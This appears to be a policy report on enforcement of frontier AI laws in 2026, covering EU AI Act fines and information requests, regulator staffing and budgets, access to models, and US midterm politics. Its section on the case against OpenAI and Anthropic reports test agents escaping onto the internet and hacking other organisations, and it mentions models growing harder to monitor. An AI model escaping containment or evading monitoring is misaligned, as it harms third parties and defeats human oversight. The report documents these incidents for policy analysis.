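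The Commission doesn't have to take these steps in order. It can use the first four powers before it "opens proceedings", which means starting a case that could end in a fine. It can also keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the Act. This is the nearest European equivalent to the US export directive against Anthropic, but the Commission, unlike the US government, has to identify a suspected breach of a published law.

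Fining a company takes much longer. The developer has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings and can appeal any fine to the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. The Commission normally has five years from the breach to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts the five-year period, up to a limit of ten years (not counting time spent in court), so a slow investigation is unlikely to run out of time.

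### The fine for ignoring a request

Commentaries disagree about the maximum fine for a developer that ignores a request or refuses access to a model. Christoph puts it at 1% of worldwide turnover or €7.5 million, and Mondaq puts it at 3% or €15 million.

Mondaq is right, because the European Commission's *Article 101* sets one ceiling of 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It applies to breaking the Act's rules on GPAI models, ignoring a request or answering it misleadingly, disobeying a corrective measure, and refusing access for an evaluation. The lower figures match the ceiling in Article 99 for misleading national authorities about AI systems, which may be where the confusion comes from. For a developer with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million rather than €200 million.

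A single ceiling makes sense, because if the fine for not answering were much lower than the fine for the breach, a company with something to hide would do better to stay silent. But the Commission would be very unlikely to demand 3% for a late reply. It can impose a fine only if it finds that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and it must consider how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted.

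### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, 22 days after its powers began, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents GPAI developers and who saw the process at first hand (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Mondaq's date of 29 August can't be right, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had already reported the requests on the 26th. The 29th was a Saturday, and Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, wrote about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend, so Mondaq probably used the date of her post.

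Virkkunen later said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions about safety, and about twenty others had received questions about copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko*. Her figures roughly match the official total of more than 30 in The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Mondaq reports that more than 30 companies received the copyright questions, apparently because it applied the overall total to that group alone.

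The safety questions covered three subjects:

- how companies protect their models from theft and other threats, including whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of
- whether outside experts test the models
- how companies monitor the models after release

Besides asking these companies what they did, the AI Office sent them guidance on how it expected outside testing to work. The other companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules and provide summaries of their training data. So about two-thirds of the companies in this first use of the EU's powers received questions about copyright, which has little to do with catastrophic risk.

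The Commission confirmed how many companies had received questions but named none of them, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Virkkunen then confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among them, TVN24 reports.

Each request was titled "Simple request for information", but the European Commission's *Article 91*, which governs requests to GPAI developers, does not provide for optional requests. A developer "shall supply" the information, and Article 101 allows fines for failing to do so. Virkkunen had also said before August that answering would become mandatory, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Mondaq explains that for certain AI systems, as opposed to models, the AI Office can choose between a simple request, which a company may ignore, and a formal decision.

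The requests were therefore binding despite their title. A company that ignored one might still argue that the title misled it and that its silence was neither intentional nor negligent. Article 91 would slightly strengthen that argument, because it requires the Commission to warn companies of fines for wrong or incomplete answers but doesn't mention a warning about failing to answer. The Commission could avoid this dispute by changing the title.

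### The case against OpenAI and Anthropic

During the summer, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing got onto the internet and broke into other organisations' computer systems. Both companies told the Commission before the incidents became public, according to Euronext's *EU talks OpenAI Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. They also handed over documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office found these documents insufficient and then made formal requests.

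The pressure increased during the autumn:

| Date (2026) | Step |
|---|---|
| 9 October | The Commission's scientific panel holds a special meeting on loss of control |
| 6 November | The AI Office sends OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents |
| 24 November | The Commission has the companies' replies |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that formal proceedings could open in December or January |

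The November questions were much more specific than the August ones. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* gives the date of the replies.

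People familiar with the matter expected the Commission to open proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI within weeks, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent the companies requests and was assessing their answers. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing them on 6 December.

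The episode suggests that the EU's reporting duty only partly works. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen says that both companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She adds that developers sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. This last problem is the most serious, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed.

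Any case would face at least two legal obstacles. The AI Act exempts research activities, and the agents escaped during tests, so lawyers have questioned whether the Act covers the incidents. Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. KultureGeek points out that Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess the risks of developing them as well as selling them. The Commission's reading seems reasonable for a company that already has such models on the European market, but less clearly so for a model the company hasn't released.

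The other obstacle is timing. The incidents became public in July, when the companies already had duties under Article 55 but the Commission could not yet fine them. The companies may argue that the power to fine does not cover earlier conduct. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that a poor risk assessment remained in use after 2 August, which may be one reason it asked what the companies had changed.

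If the research exemption turns out to be broad, the EU will have stronger powers than California, but its law will not fully cover internal use of models, which S.B. 53 regulates.

### California, New York and South Korea

California gained the power to fine large frontier developers in January 2026, seven months before the EU did, but no fine under S.B. 53 appears to be public. The other laws are too new, or too lenient in their first year, for the absence of fines under them to mean much.

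| Law | Fines possible from | Public enforcement by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (GPAI models) | 2 August 2026 | Requests for information to more than 30 companies |
| California S.B. 53 | 1 January 2026 | No known fines |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | January 2027 at the earliest | No fines during the grace period |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Not yet in effect |
| Illinois S.B. 315 | 1 January 2027 | Not yet in effect |

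In November Virkkunen told reporters that several American states were also investigating, apparently referring to the summer's incidents. She did not name the states or the laws, and a state attorney general could be relying on general consumer protection law. *Top 10 enforcement patterns in AI regulation (July 2026 update)* (Sun, 2026) reports that California's attorney general has investigated one frontier developer, xAI, but over sexual deepfakes made with its Grok model.

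S.B. 53 may not have required OpenAI and Anthropic to report what happened, because its narrow definition of a critical safety incident could easily leave out cases where an agent breaks into another company's servers without hurting anyone. The EU's Code of Practice does cover serious cybersecurity breaches.

California could still ask whether the two companies had followed their own published safety frameworks, since failing to follow one is a violation even if nobody is hurt. But if the companies made few commitments in those frameworks about containing agents during tests, the attorney general would have little to enforce.

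South Korea's grace period of at least a year covers only fines, so in principle the science ministry can still order a developer to correct a safety problem. A fine for a safety failure can only come after such an order, so a second year without fines would be weak evidence of leniency, weaker than a second year without any orders.

New York and Illinois will gain their enforcement powers in January 2027, and South Korea's grace period could end three weeks later. By early 2028 it should be much easier to judge whether governments other than the EU intend to enforce their laws.

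### Enforcement under older laws

Regulators have acted against frontier developers, but mostly under laws that weren't written for AI. Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT in 2023 and fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024. In June 2026 Canada's privacy commissioner found that Grok's image generator had broken privacy law. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission is using consumer protection law. Sun counts more than 1,825 regulatory measures on AI and privacy, data protection or cybersecurity, across 133 jurisdictions. That count covers all kinds of activity, including new rules and guidance, so it doesn't show how many companies regulators have punished.

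According to Sun, Italy's fine against OpenAI was annulled on appeal in March 2026 on jurisdictional grounds, without a ruling on whether the company had broken the law. The AI Act should make such jurisdictional defeats less likely, because a single European regulator supervises GPAI developers. Still, the Italian case is a reason not to treat an announced fine as final, especially when the law is new and no court has interpreted it.

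Sun concluded in July that governments were introducing binding rules on frontier models faster than they were enforcing them. The AI Office has since narrowed that gap, but the American states are still introducing rules faster than they enforce them.

### Whether developers comply

Fines are a poor measure of compliance, since a country where every developer obeyed the law would also have none. Direct evidence of compliance is scarce. The Commission has written that most of the relevant developers signed the Code of Practice and are implementing it. Anyone can check who signed, but the Commission gave no figures for implementation and relied largely on private talks with the companies.

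The clearest sign of non-compliance comes from the AI Office's copyright requests. According to Mondaq, the office sent these to companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data and had not joined the informal talks. Developers have had to publish such summaries since August 2025, but some of these companies may not have been required to yet, because models already on the market at that time have until August 2027 to comply. The requests also can't show what share of all developers complies, because the office chose these companies for their missing summaries.

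The ratings by the Future of Life Institute and SaferAI don't measure compliance with any law. A proper study of compliance would compare each published framework with the legal requirements, then check whether the company did what its framework promised. The second step is harder because it requires internal records that outsiders don't have. Illinois will give auditors access to those records from 2028.

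Regulators have sources of information other than the developers. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has opened separate channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Businesses that build products on someone else's model also have a legal right to complain about its developer. They may be the most useful source, because they use the model every day and lose money when its documentation is wrong.

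### Comparison with the Digital Services Act

The Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, offers a rough yardstick. It involves the same regulator, many of the same political pressures and a similar set of powers. The comparison favours the AI Office on its first steps:

| Step | Digital Services Act (largest platforms) | AI Act (GPAI models) |
|---|---|---|
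| Duties began | August 2023 | August 2025 |
| Power to fine began | August 2023 | August 2026 |
| First formal proceedings | December 2023, against X | Expected in December 2026 or January 2027 |
| First fine | December 2025, against X | None |

Christoph notes that the Commission opened its first case under the Digital Services Act within months, then opened others against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta, but fined nobody in the first year. He thinks the early cases still mattered because platforms that had treated the law as a formality began to take it more seriously. The AI Office would be on nearly the same schedule if it opened proceedings by January.

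The AI Office had a head start. Developers' duties applied for a year before the office could enforce them, and it spent that year in talks with developers. Under the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms' duties and the power to enforce them took effect at the same time. But Christoph writes that the team enforcing that act had more staff and years of experience with competition law. Since the first difference favors the AI Office and the second favors the Digital Services Act team, a gap of a month or two between their schedules would mean little.

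The Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million, about 27 months after it gained its powers. At the same pace, it would first fine a GPAI developer around November 2028. Any model involved in the summer's incidents would be more than two years old by then, and most customers would probably have moved on to its successors. This partly supports the theory that law is too slow for AI. The theory applies less to corrective measures and emergency orders, which the Commission can use without first issuing a fine.

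The Commission has also applied the Digital Services Act to AI. In January 2026 it opened an investigation of X over sexual images made with Grok, Help Net Security reports. It could use the Act because Grok is part of a large platform. It could not have used the Act against a developer that sells its model directly to businesses.

### How much a few months can show

The absence of fines after four months is almost no evidence about whether the Commission will impose them, because a determined regulator and a timid one would both begin by asking questions.

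The requests themselves are slightly better evidence. They show that the AI Office was ready to act within weeks and to put binding questions to the best-known American developers. This counts against the view that the EU would never use its powers. But answering questions is a small burden for a developer, and Leicht predicted that the EU would give way once its rules began to hurt.

Formal proceedings would be a better test of that prediction, because they would carry political risk. Bloomberg notes that the cases could worsen relations with the United States, whose president has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. If the Commission goes ahead, it will have accepted some risk of retaliation, though less than a large fine would bring. If it doesn't, outsiders may find it hard to tell whether it gave in to US pressure, got satisfactory answers, or concluded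 that it would lose in court because of the research exemption. The Commission could help a great deal by explaining its decision.

The public record could also understate what the AI Office has achieved, because most of its contact with developers is private and a company that fixed a problem after a meeting would have no reason to announce it. The record could also make compliance look better than it is, since the AI Office still relies heavily on what companies tell it. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, a group of civil society organisations, researchers and members of the European Parliament complained in November that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They urged the EU to verify those declarations and to use all of its powers, up to market removal and fines.

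The Commission could start on this by evaluating a model. An evaluation would be more informative than another round of questions, because officials could compare a developer's answers with the model's behaviour. But the Commission would need people who can test a frontier model at least as well as the company that built it.

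## Regulatory capacity: staff, money, expertise and access to models

When the AI Office gained its power to fine developers in August 2026, the unit that supervises the most advanced models had about 40 people. UK AISI, which can't fine anyone, had about 250 a year earlier. CAISI, the American testing centre, received $10 million from Congress in 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. These three bodies do most of the democracies' official testing and supervision of frontier models, and they differ widely in what they have to work with:

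| | EU AI Office | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting money | €46.5 million | £100 million | $10 million (fiscal 2024) |
| Money in 2026 | – | About $80–90 million a year | $10 million, or $15 million with part of a loan |
| Staff, December 2024 | About 85 | Over 150 | – |
| Staff, autumn 2025 | Over 125 | About 250 (August) | – |
| Staff, mid-2026 | Over 140 | Over three times CAISI's | Under a third of UK AISI's |
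| Technical staff | Most of a safety unit of about 40 (2026) | About 90 (August 2025) | – |
| Legal powers over developers | Since August 2026: documents, evaluations, orders, fines | None | None |
| Access to models before release | Voluntary until August 2026; legal reach over unreleased models unsettled | Voluntary | Voluntary, with five developers |

The starting sums may cover different periods, so they are only a rough guide. The British figure for 2026 is inferred from two published comparisons with CAISI.

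### How many people the AI Office has

Reports of the AI Office's size differ, mostly because they describe different dates. In May 2024 the Commission expected the office to have more than 140 staff when it started work that June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). That December, *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024) put the total at about 85, of whom only about 30 were implementing the AI Act. Axel Voss is a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act. By autumn 2025 the office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

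The AI Office had 140 staff by June 2026, when Virkkunen gave that figure to Parliament (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*). It therefore took about two years to reach the size the Commission had announced for its first day. Its net growth was only about 15 people in a period when it had planned to hire 35.

The older figure of 125 persisted because the European Commission's *European AI Office* page still gave it in May 2026. *The Enforcement Desk* (Nair, 2026), an article on an apparently machine-written news site, gives 165, which seems to be the outdated 125 plus 40 jobs that the Commission had only just advertised. Adding those jobs to the correct figure of 140 gives 180, which the office will reach only if it fills every post and nobody leaves.

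The Associated Press's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported in July that the office was expanding by 38 people. This probably refers to the same 40 jobs, which the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) schedules for 2027. The Commission reserves the right to postpone or stop the recruitment if the budget falls short.

For frontier models, the size of the office's two enforcement units matters more than its total staff. The other four units handle subjects such as robotics, health and AI for social good. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 people in the two enforcement units in August 2026. One of them, the safety unit, supervises the most advanced models. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reports 36 staff in that unit in late July,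 and tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, relaying Politico, reports 37. Virkkunen had said "over 40" in June, and a September New York Times article, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, says about 40. A few departures, or a different way of counting temporary staff, would explain these differences.

The AI Office sent safety questions to about ten companies in August, so the unit has roughly four people per company. Those four have to cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and mass manipulation, and some of them are presumably managers or lawyers.

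National regulators can't make up the difference. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes that only the AI Office has the power to enforce the Act's rules on GPAI models. Kai Zenner, an adviser to Voss, also said in 2025 that most member states were "almost broke" and were losing technical staff they needed to AI companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *EU AI Act Enforcement Hampered By Lack of Funding, Expertise* (2025).

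The office's workload is also growing. In November 2025 it wanted 53 more staff to run a testing scheme for companies and handle the extra supervision that the Digital Omnibus would give it (Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*). Most of them can't have started by June, because the office's total headcount had changed so little.

Estimates of how many staff the office needs are much higher than the number it has. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people to supervise GPAI models by 2030. That is four times the present size of the safety unit and more than twice that of the two enforcement units together. If the Commission fills all 40 posts in 2027, the two units will have about 111 people. Voss wanted them to have over 200 by the end of 2025.

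Both estimates come from people who want stronger enforcement, and nobody has much experience of how many officials it takes to supervise a frontier developer. But the estimates are in line with what the Commission considered necessary for a comparable law, the Digital Services Act. According to Voss, Virkkunen promised 200 staff for that law's team by the end of 2025.

### Why recruitment is slow

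Low pay relative to AI companies and slow hiring both make it hard for the AI Office to recruit technical staff. In 2025 its job advertisements offered between $55,000 and $120,000, with very low taxes, according to Transformer's article on hiring. That is more than most European employers pay, but technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn over $1 million a year. Hiring takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait.

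The office can hire only EU citizens, which excludes most of the world's AI researchers, including British ones. Many of the Europeans who qualify have already moved to the United States, or prefer London or Paris to Brussels. The office is also under informal pressure to balance the nationalities of its staff.

The posts for 2027 have some of the same drawbacks. They start with one-year contracts, which the Commission can extend to six years at most, even for officials who become good at testing models. Candidates also have to speak a second EU language and pass the EU's standard selection tests. The call covers lawyers, paralegals and operations staff as well as technology specialists, and doesn't say how many of the 40 will be able to test a model.

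The office had particular trouble finding leaders. It had no permanent head of AI safety until December 2025, when the Commission chose Matthieu Delescluse, an official with two decades in digital policy (Bertuzzi (2025)). He has a doctorate in neuroscience but, according to tportal, no direct background in AI safety. A chief scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford University, was in place by August 2026. The Code of Practice, the main guide to what developers must do, was finished before the office had permanently filled either job.

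The UK avoided many of these problems by design. UK AISI can pay more than normal civil service rates, hires people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs, and started outside much of the usual bureaucracy. It hired Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. At least two people left the AI Office for UK AISI in 2025, although the AI Office had earlier recruited someone from UK AISI.

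This comparison suggests that governments can compete for AI talent even though they can't match the highest salaries. UK AISI grew from over 150 people to about 250 in roughly eight months. Much of the AI Office's staff shortage comes from rules that the EU could change.

### What CAISI has and what it might get

American discussions of CAISI's budget often mix money that Congress has provided with money that somebody has merely suggested. The amounts are:

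| Status | Amount |
|---|---|
| Enacted for fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026 | $10 million a year |
| Loan from a federal technology fund | $10 million across fiscal 2025 and 2026 |
| Requested by the administration for fiscal 2027 | $28 million |
| Proposed in a House bill, H.R. 9363 | $20 million a year |
| Proposed by the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte | About $100 million a year |

FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports the enacted amounts and the two proposals. The request appears in *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation by officials of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency. The presentation puts CAISI's current budget at $11 million, slightly above the appropriation that others report.

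The request would multiply CAISI's budget by about two and a half, but it is part of a plan to shrink NIST. The administration wants to cut the agency's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, which would reduce funding for the scientists on whom some of CAISI's standards work depends. The House's first version of the budget gives the laboratories about the same total as the administration requested, but the presentation doesn't list CAISI's share separately.

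H.R. 9363 would give CAISI a basis in law, which it currently lacks. It would only authorise the $20 million, which Congress would still have to appropriate. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that a House budget rule capped the bill at $20 million. Obernolte offered an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need.

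IFP, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has tried to work that out. It added up the tasks that Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gives to CAISI and estimated the cost of doing them:

- A limited centre, which runs basic tests and sets baseline standards, would cost $26 million a year.
- A fully equipped one would cost up to $84 million. About $52 million of this is for the four main kinds of work, and the rest pays for management, overheads, contractors and computing.

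IFP assumes that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, CAISI's $10 million would pay for fewer than 30 people even if it spent nothing on computing. The estimate is rough because IFP applies one high salary to everyone, including administrators. But its allowance for computing, 8% of staff and overhead costs, may be too low as tests get longer. Even so, the administration's own request is close to IFP's figure for a limited centre, which suggests that officials also think the present budget is too small.

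Estimates of the funding gap between CAISI and UK AISI differ mainly in whether they count the loan. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) says that CAISI gets about one-eighth as much as its British counterpart, counting only CAISI's $10 million appropriation. Transformer says that the British institute gets almost six times as much as CAISI, but it also counts half of the loan, which brings CAISI's funding to $15 million. The two comparisons roughly agree about the British budget, which would be about $80 million by the first and almost $90 million by the second.

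The loan was for a narrower purpose than CAISI's full mission and ends with fiscal 2026, so the one-eighth figure better reflects CAISI's reliable funding. The requested $28 million would raise CAISI's funding to about a third of the British level. The gap is far wider as a share of public spending. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match the share that the UK spends on its institute.

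CAISI is only part of American capacity. The June 2026 order put the National Security Agency, which has far more money than CAISI, in charge of the classified hacking tests. The agency's testing may be excellent, but outsiders can't check it.

### CAISI's leaders, reports and independence

The Biden administration created CAISI in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Lutnick renamed it in June 2025 and shifted its focus towards national security and foreign models, according to IFP, though it kept testing American models. Transformer describes its staff as some of the strongest technical people in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI.

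CAISI lost two directors in about three months in 2026. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in April, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic, according to Transformer. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that, according to a Commerce Department official, Fall's appointment had always been temporary. Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, then became acting director, and CAISI still had no permanent leader in November.

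The centre also became less visible. In May the Commerce Department removed a description of its testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website without explanation. In June, according to Transformer, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House on 30 June to let CAISI resume publication. In his letter, he pointed out that CAISI had published research on security flaws in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). There is a good case for keeping some information about how well American models can hack secret, but it applies less clearly to security flaws in Chinese models, so a blanket halt seems to go further than security requires.

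The White House has meanwhile taken more control of CAISI. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which summarises a report by The Information, in about April Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage it. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials into the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

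Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to suit the industry. The administration's reason is that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had kept CAISI too far from decisions, and the events of June support this. CAISI had apparently tested Anthropic's model days before the export directive, and Fall had reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities. But Transformer found that the tests had little influence on the outcome, which depended on a struggle among presidential advisers and business leaders.

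Letting outsiders see a testing body's results is a more important safeguard than keeping it distant from political leaders. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the British prime minister, and in 2025 the institute appointed a former official of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, as interim director. Yet OpenAI's and Anthropic's published reports on their mid-2026 models list several weaknesses that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. CAISI may have found weaknesses that the companies didn't list, but it can't show that it did as long as it publishes nothing.

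### Getting access to Mythos

A testing body also needs a model to test. The UK and the EU had very different experiences with Anthropic's Mythos.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave an early version of its Mythos model to about 40 partner organisations, nearly all American. UK AISI also got access, according to Diena.lt's *„Anthropic“ suteikė ES prieigą prie DI modelio „Mythos“*, so Leicht's description of the first list as entirely American needs qualifying. The EU got no access. The Commission sent officials to San Francisco to ask for it, and by the start of June Anthropic had made an offer to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The two sides still had to settle the terms, including how much of the EU's own systems Anthropic could see through the model.

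ENISA gained access to Mythos 5 in September, as Boursorama's *L'UE peut enfin accéder à Mythos* reported on the 10th. That was 156 days after Anthropic announced the first version of Mythos and 93 days after it released Mythos 5. ENISA already had access to OpenAI's most advanced models, including GPT-6 Astra.

Anthropic and the American government both contributed to the delay. TechRadar's *L'UE veut discuter avec Anthropic pour obtenir un accès au modèle d'IA* cites a Bloomberg report that White House officials had rejected the company's plan to give Mythos to dozens more organisations. The export directive then stopped all foreign access for part of June. Access was uneven even inside the American government. According to IFP, the agency that defends critical infrastructure against cyberattacks still didn't have Mythos weeks after its release.

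The Next Web reported in July that the AI Office and its outside evaluators had struggled to get access to Mythos and some other frontier models. ENISA's access doesn't solve that problem, because ENISA can use Mythos to look for security flaws in European software but doesn't enforce the AI Act. The AI Office has been able to demand access since August, yet in September the Commission credited ENISA's access to "constructive collaboration" with Anthropic, not to the office's new powers.

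UK AISI got the model five months before an agency of a much larger market, possibly because technical expertise helps more than legal power in getting access. The institute could offer Anthropic useful testing, and the company had an interest in a credible outside check. But the UK is also a close intelligence partner of the United States, which may have mattered as much to the White House, and one case isn't enough to separate the two explanations.

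The British institute's access to models has improved. In April 2024 it was reportedly still waiting for three of the four developers that had promised access to provide it. Two years later it was among the first outsiders to test the industry's most closely guarded model. No law required the developer to give this access, so the developer could legally end it.

### Growth compared with the companies

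The three bodies have grown at very different rates since 2024:

| Body | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office, staff | 85 (December 2024) | 140 (June 2026) | 65% in 18 months, or about 39% a year |
| UK AISI, staff | 150 (December 2024) | 250 (August 2025) | 67% in 8 months |
| CAISI, appropriation | $10 million (fiscal 2024) | $10 million (fiscal 2026) | None |

CAISI's appropriation didn't grow, so any increase in developers' spending left it further behind. In 2024, private investment in American AI was already more than 10,000 times CAISI's appropriation ($109 billion against $10 million). Transformer reports that a few researchers have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and a single package of $100 million would fund CAISI for ten years. The AI Office would have kept pace with company spending only if that spending had grown by less than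 39% a year, which is very unlikely.

Regulators don't need to match that spending. Most of it pays for chips and data centres, and a model that costs ten times as much to train doesn't take ten times as many people to test. The number of new models is a better measure of the work. Between April and mid-September 2026, three companies produced at least six major releases, or roughly one every four weeks: Anthropic's first Mythos and its Fable 5 and Mythos 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, and Kimi K3 from the Chinese developer Moonshot. The Commission advertised its 40 posts in July for people who would start in 2027. At the same pace, there would be at least five more releases between the advertisement and the first recruit's arrival.

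Each model is also taking more work to test. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that testers used to check only a model's final answer, such as whether it had booked the right flight. An agent can make a serious mistake and still reach the right result, so testers now have to examine every step. IFP adds that evaluators may have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to learn whether it solved a problem or found a way round it. Software can do some of this reading, but if a body has more models to test, each takes longer, and its staff doesn't grow, it will have to skip some models or test them less thoroughly.

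### Skill without authority, and authority without skill

UK AISI has much of the skill needed to regulate frontier AI but almost none of the authority. It can find a dangerous weakness and tell the developer, the intelligence services and other regulators, but it can't make the developer fix it. CAISI is in the same position with less money. Transformer notes that neither the developers nor the rest of the federal government is legally obliged to listen to CAISI.

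The AI Office can demand a model's weights and source code, but it needs staff who can analyse them. Zenner said in 2025 that member states' regulators also need real experts "in order to understand what companies are telling them". The office can get some expertise from outside evaluators and from its panel of 60 independent scientists. But Christoph warns that very few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models, and the companies want to hire the same people.

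American states have mostly assigned their frontier AI laws to officials who also have other duties, such as California's attorney general and its emergency services office. The exception is New York, which has a new specialised office. Large developers fund it, so it could avoid CAISI's dependence on a yearly decision by legislators. Its parent department supervises banks and insurers and so has experience inspecting companies, but it will probably have to learn how to inspect models. The frontier laws of all three states rely mainly on documents, so officials need less skill but are also limited in what they can discover.

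Of the two shortages, a lack of authority is easier to fix in principle. The British Parliament could give UK AISI legal powers in a single act, while the AI Office has to find its experts one at a time. But the UK government has put off its frontier bill since 2024, and developers might be less open with an institute that can punish them. They could reduce some of the access they now give UK AISI as a partner to the minimum the law requires.

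## Political evidence: voters, lobbying and bills before legislatures

Elected politicians decide whether CAISI gets more money and whether UK AISI gets legal powers, and they have to weigh voters' worries about AI against pressure from the industry. The best recent evidence of how they do this comes from the United States, where AI was a prominent issue in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. Voters were unhappy with the AI industry, and Democrats, who are generally keener on binding rules, won both houses of Congress. But much of the anger was about data centres, and a month later Congress still had not passed a frontier AI law.

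### What voters told pollsters

In NBC's exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and 33% called them a "major" factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. Seventy-six per cent said they would oppose a new one in their community. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that two-thirds of voters in the same poll expected AI to do society more harm than good. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, but American networks have usually shared an exit poll, so this is probably the same finding.

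Nazzaro and Frazin describe NBC's question as being about data centres, while *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes it as being about AI and data centres. A voter angry about electricity bills could answer "crucial" to either version without having an opinion on safety frameworks.

Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), written by the researchers who ran an August poll of 1,000 American adults, reports that 65% of respondents opposed building data centres in their communities, as did 52% of Republicans. When the researchers asked people to explain their views, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life, and 10% the cost of utilities. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its developers.

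These polls are strong evidence that the industry is unpopular, but they provide little evidence that voters want to impose any particular duty on frontier developers, because the pollsters didn't ask whether companies should have to test their models or report accidents.

Even clear support for regulation might not decide many votes. Nazzaro and Frazin report that voters were more concerned about the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy than about data centres. CBS News found that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. Politicians can also reduce an issue's effect on votes by changing sides. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had promised to make the state the "epicenter of AI development", then announced a halt to new data centre permits before the election. He still lost, which suggests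 that voters either didn't believe him or cared more about something else.

### Whether AI changed the results

Hashim argues in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI did not decide people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures. Researchers in Talking Points Memo think Republicans' ties to an unpopular industry may have contributed to their defeat. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) expresses a similar view in its title.

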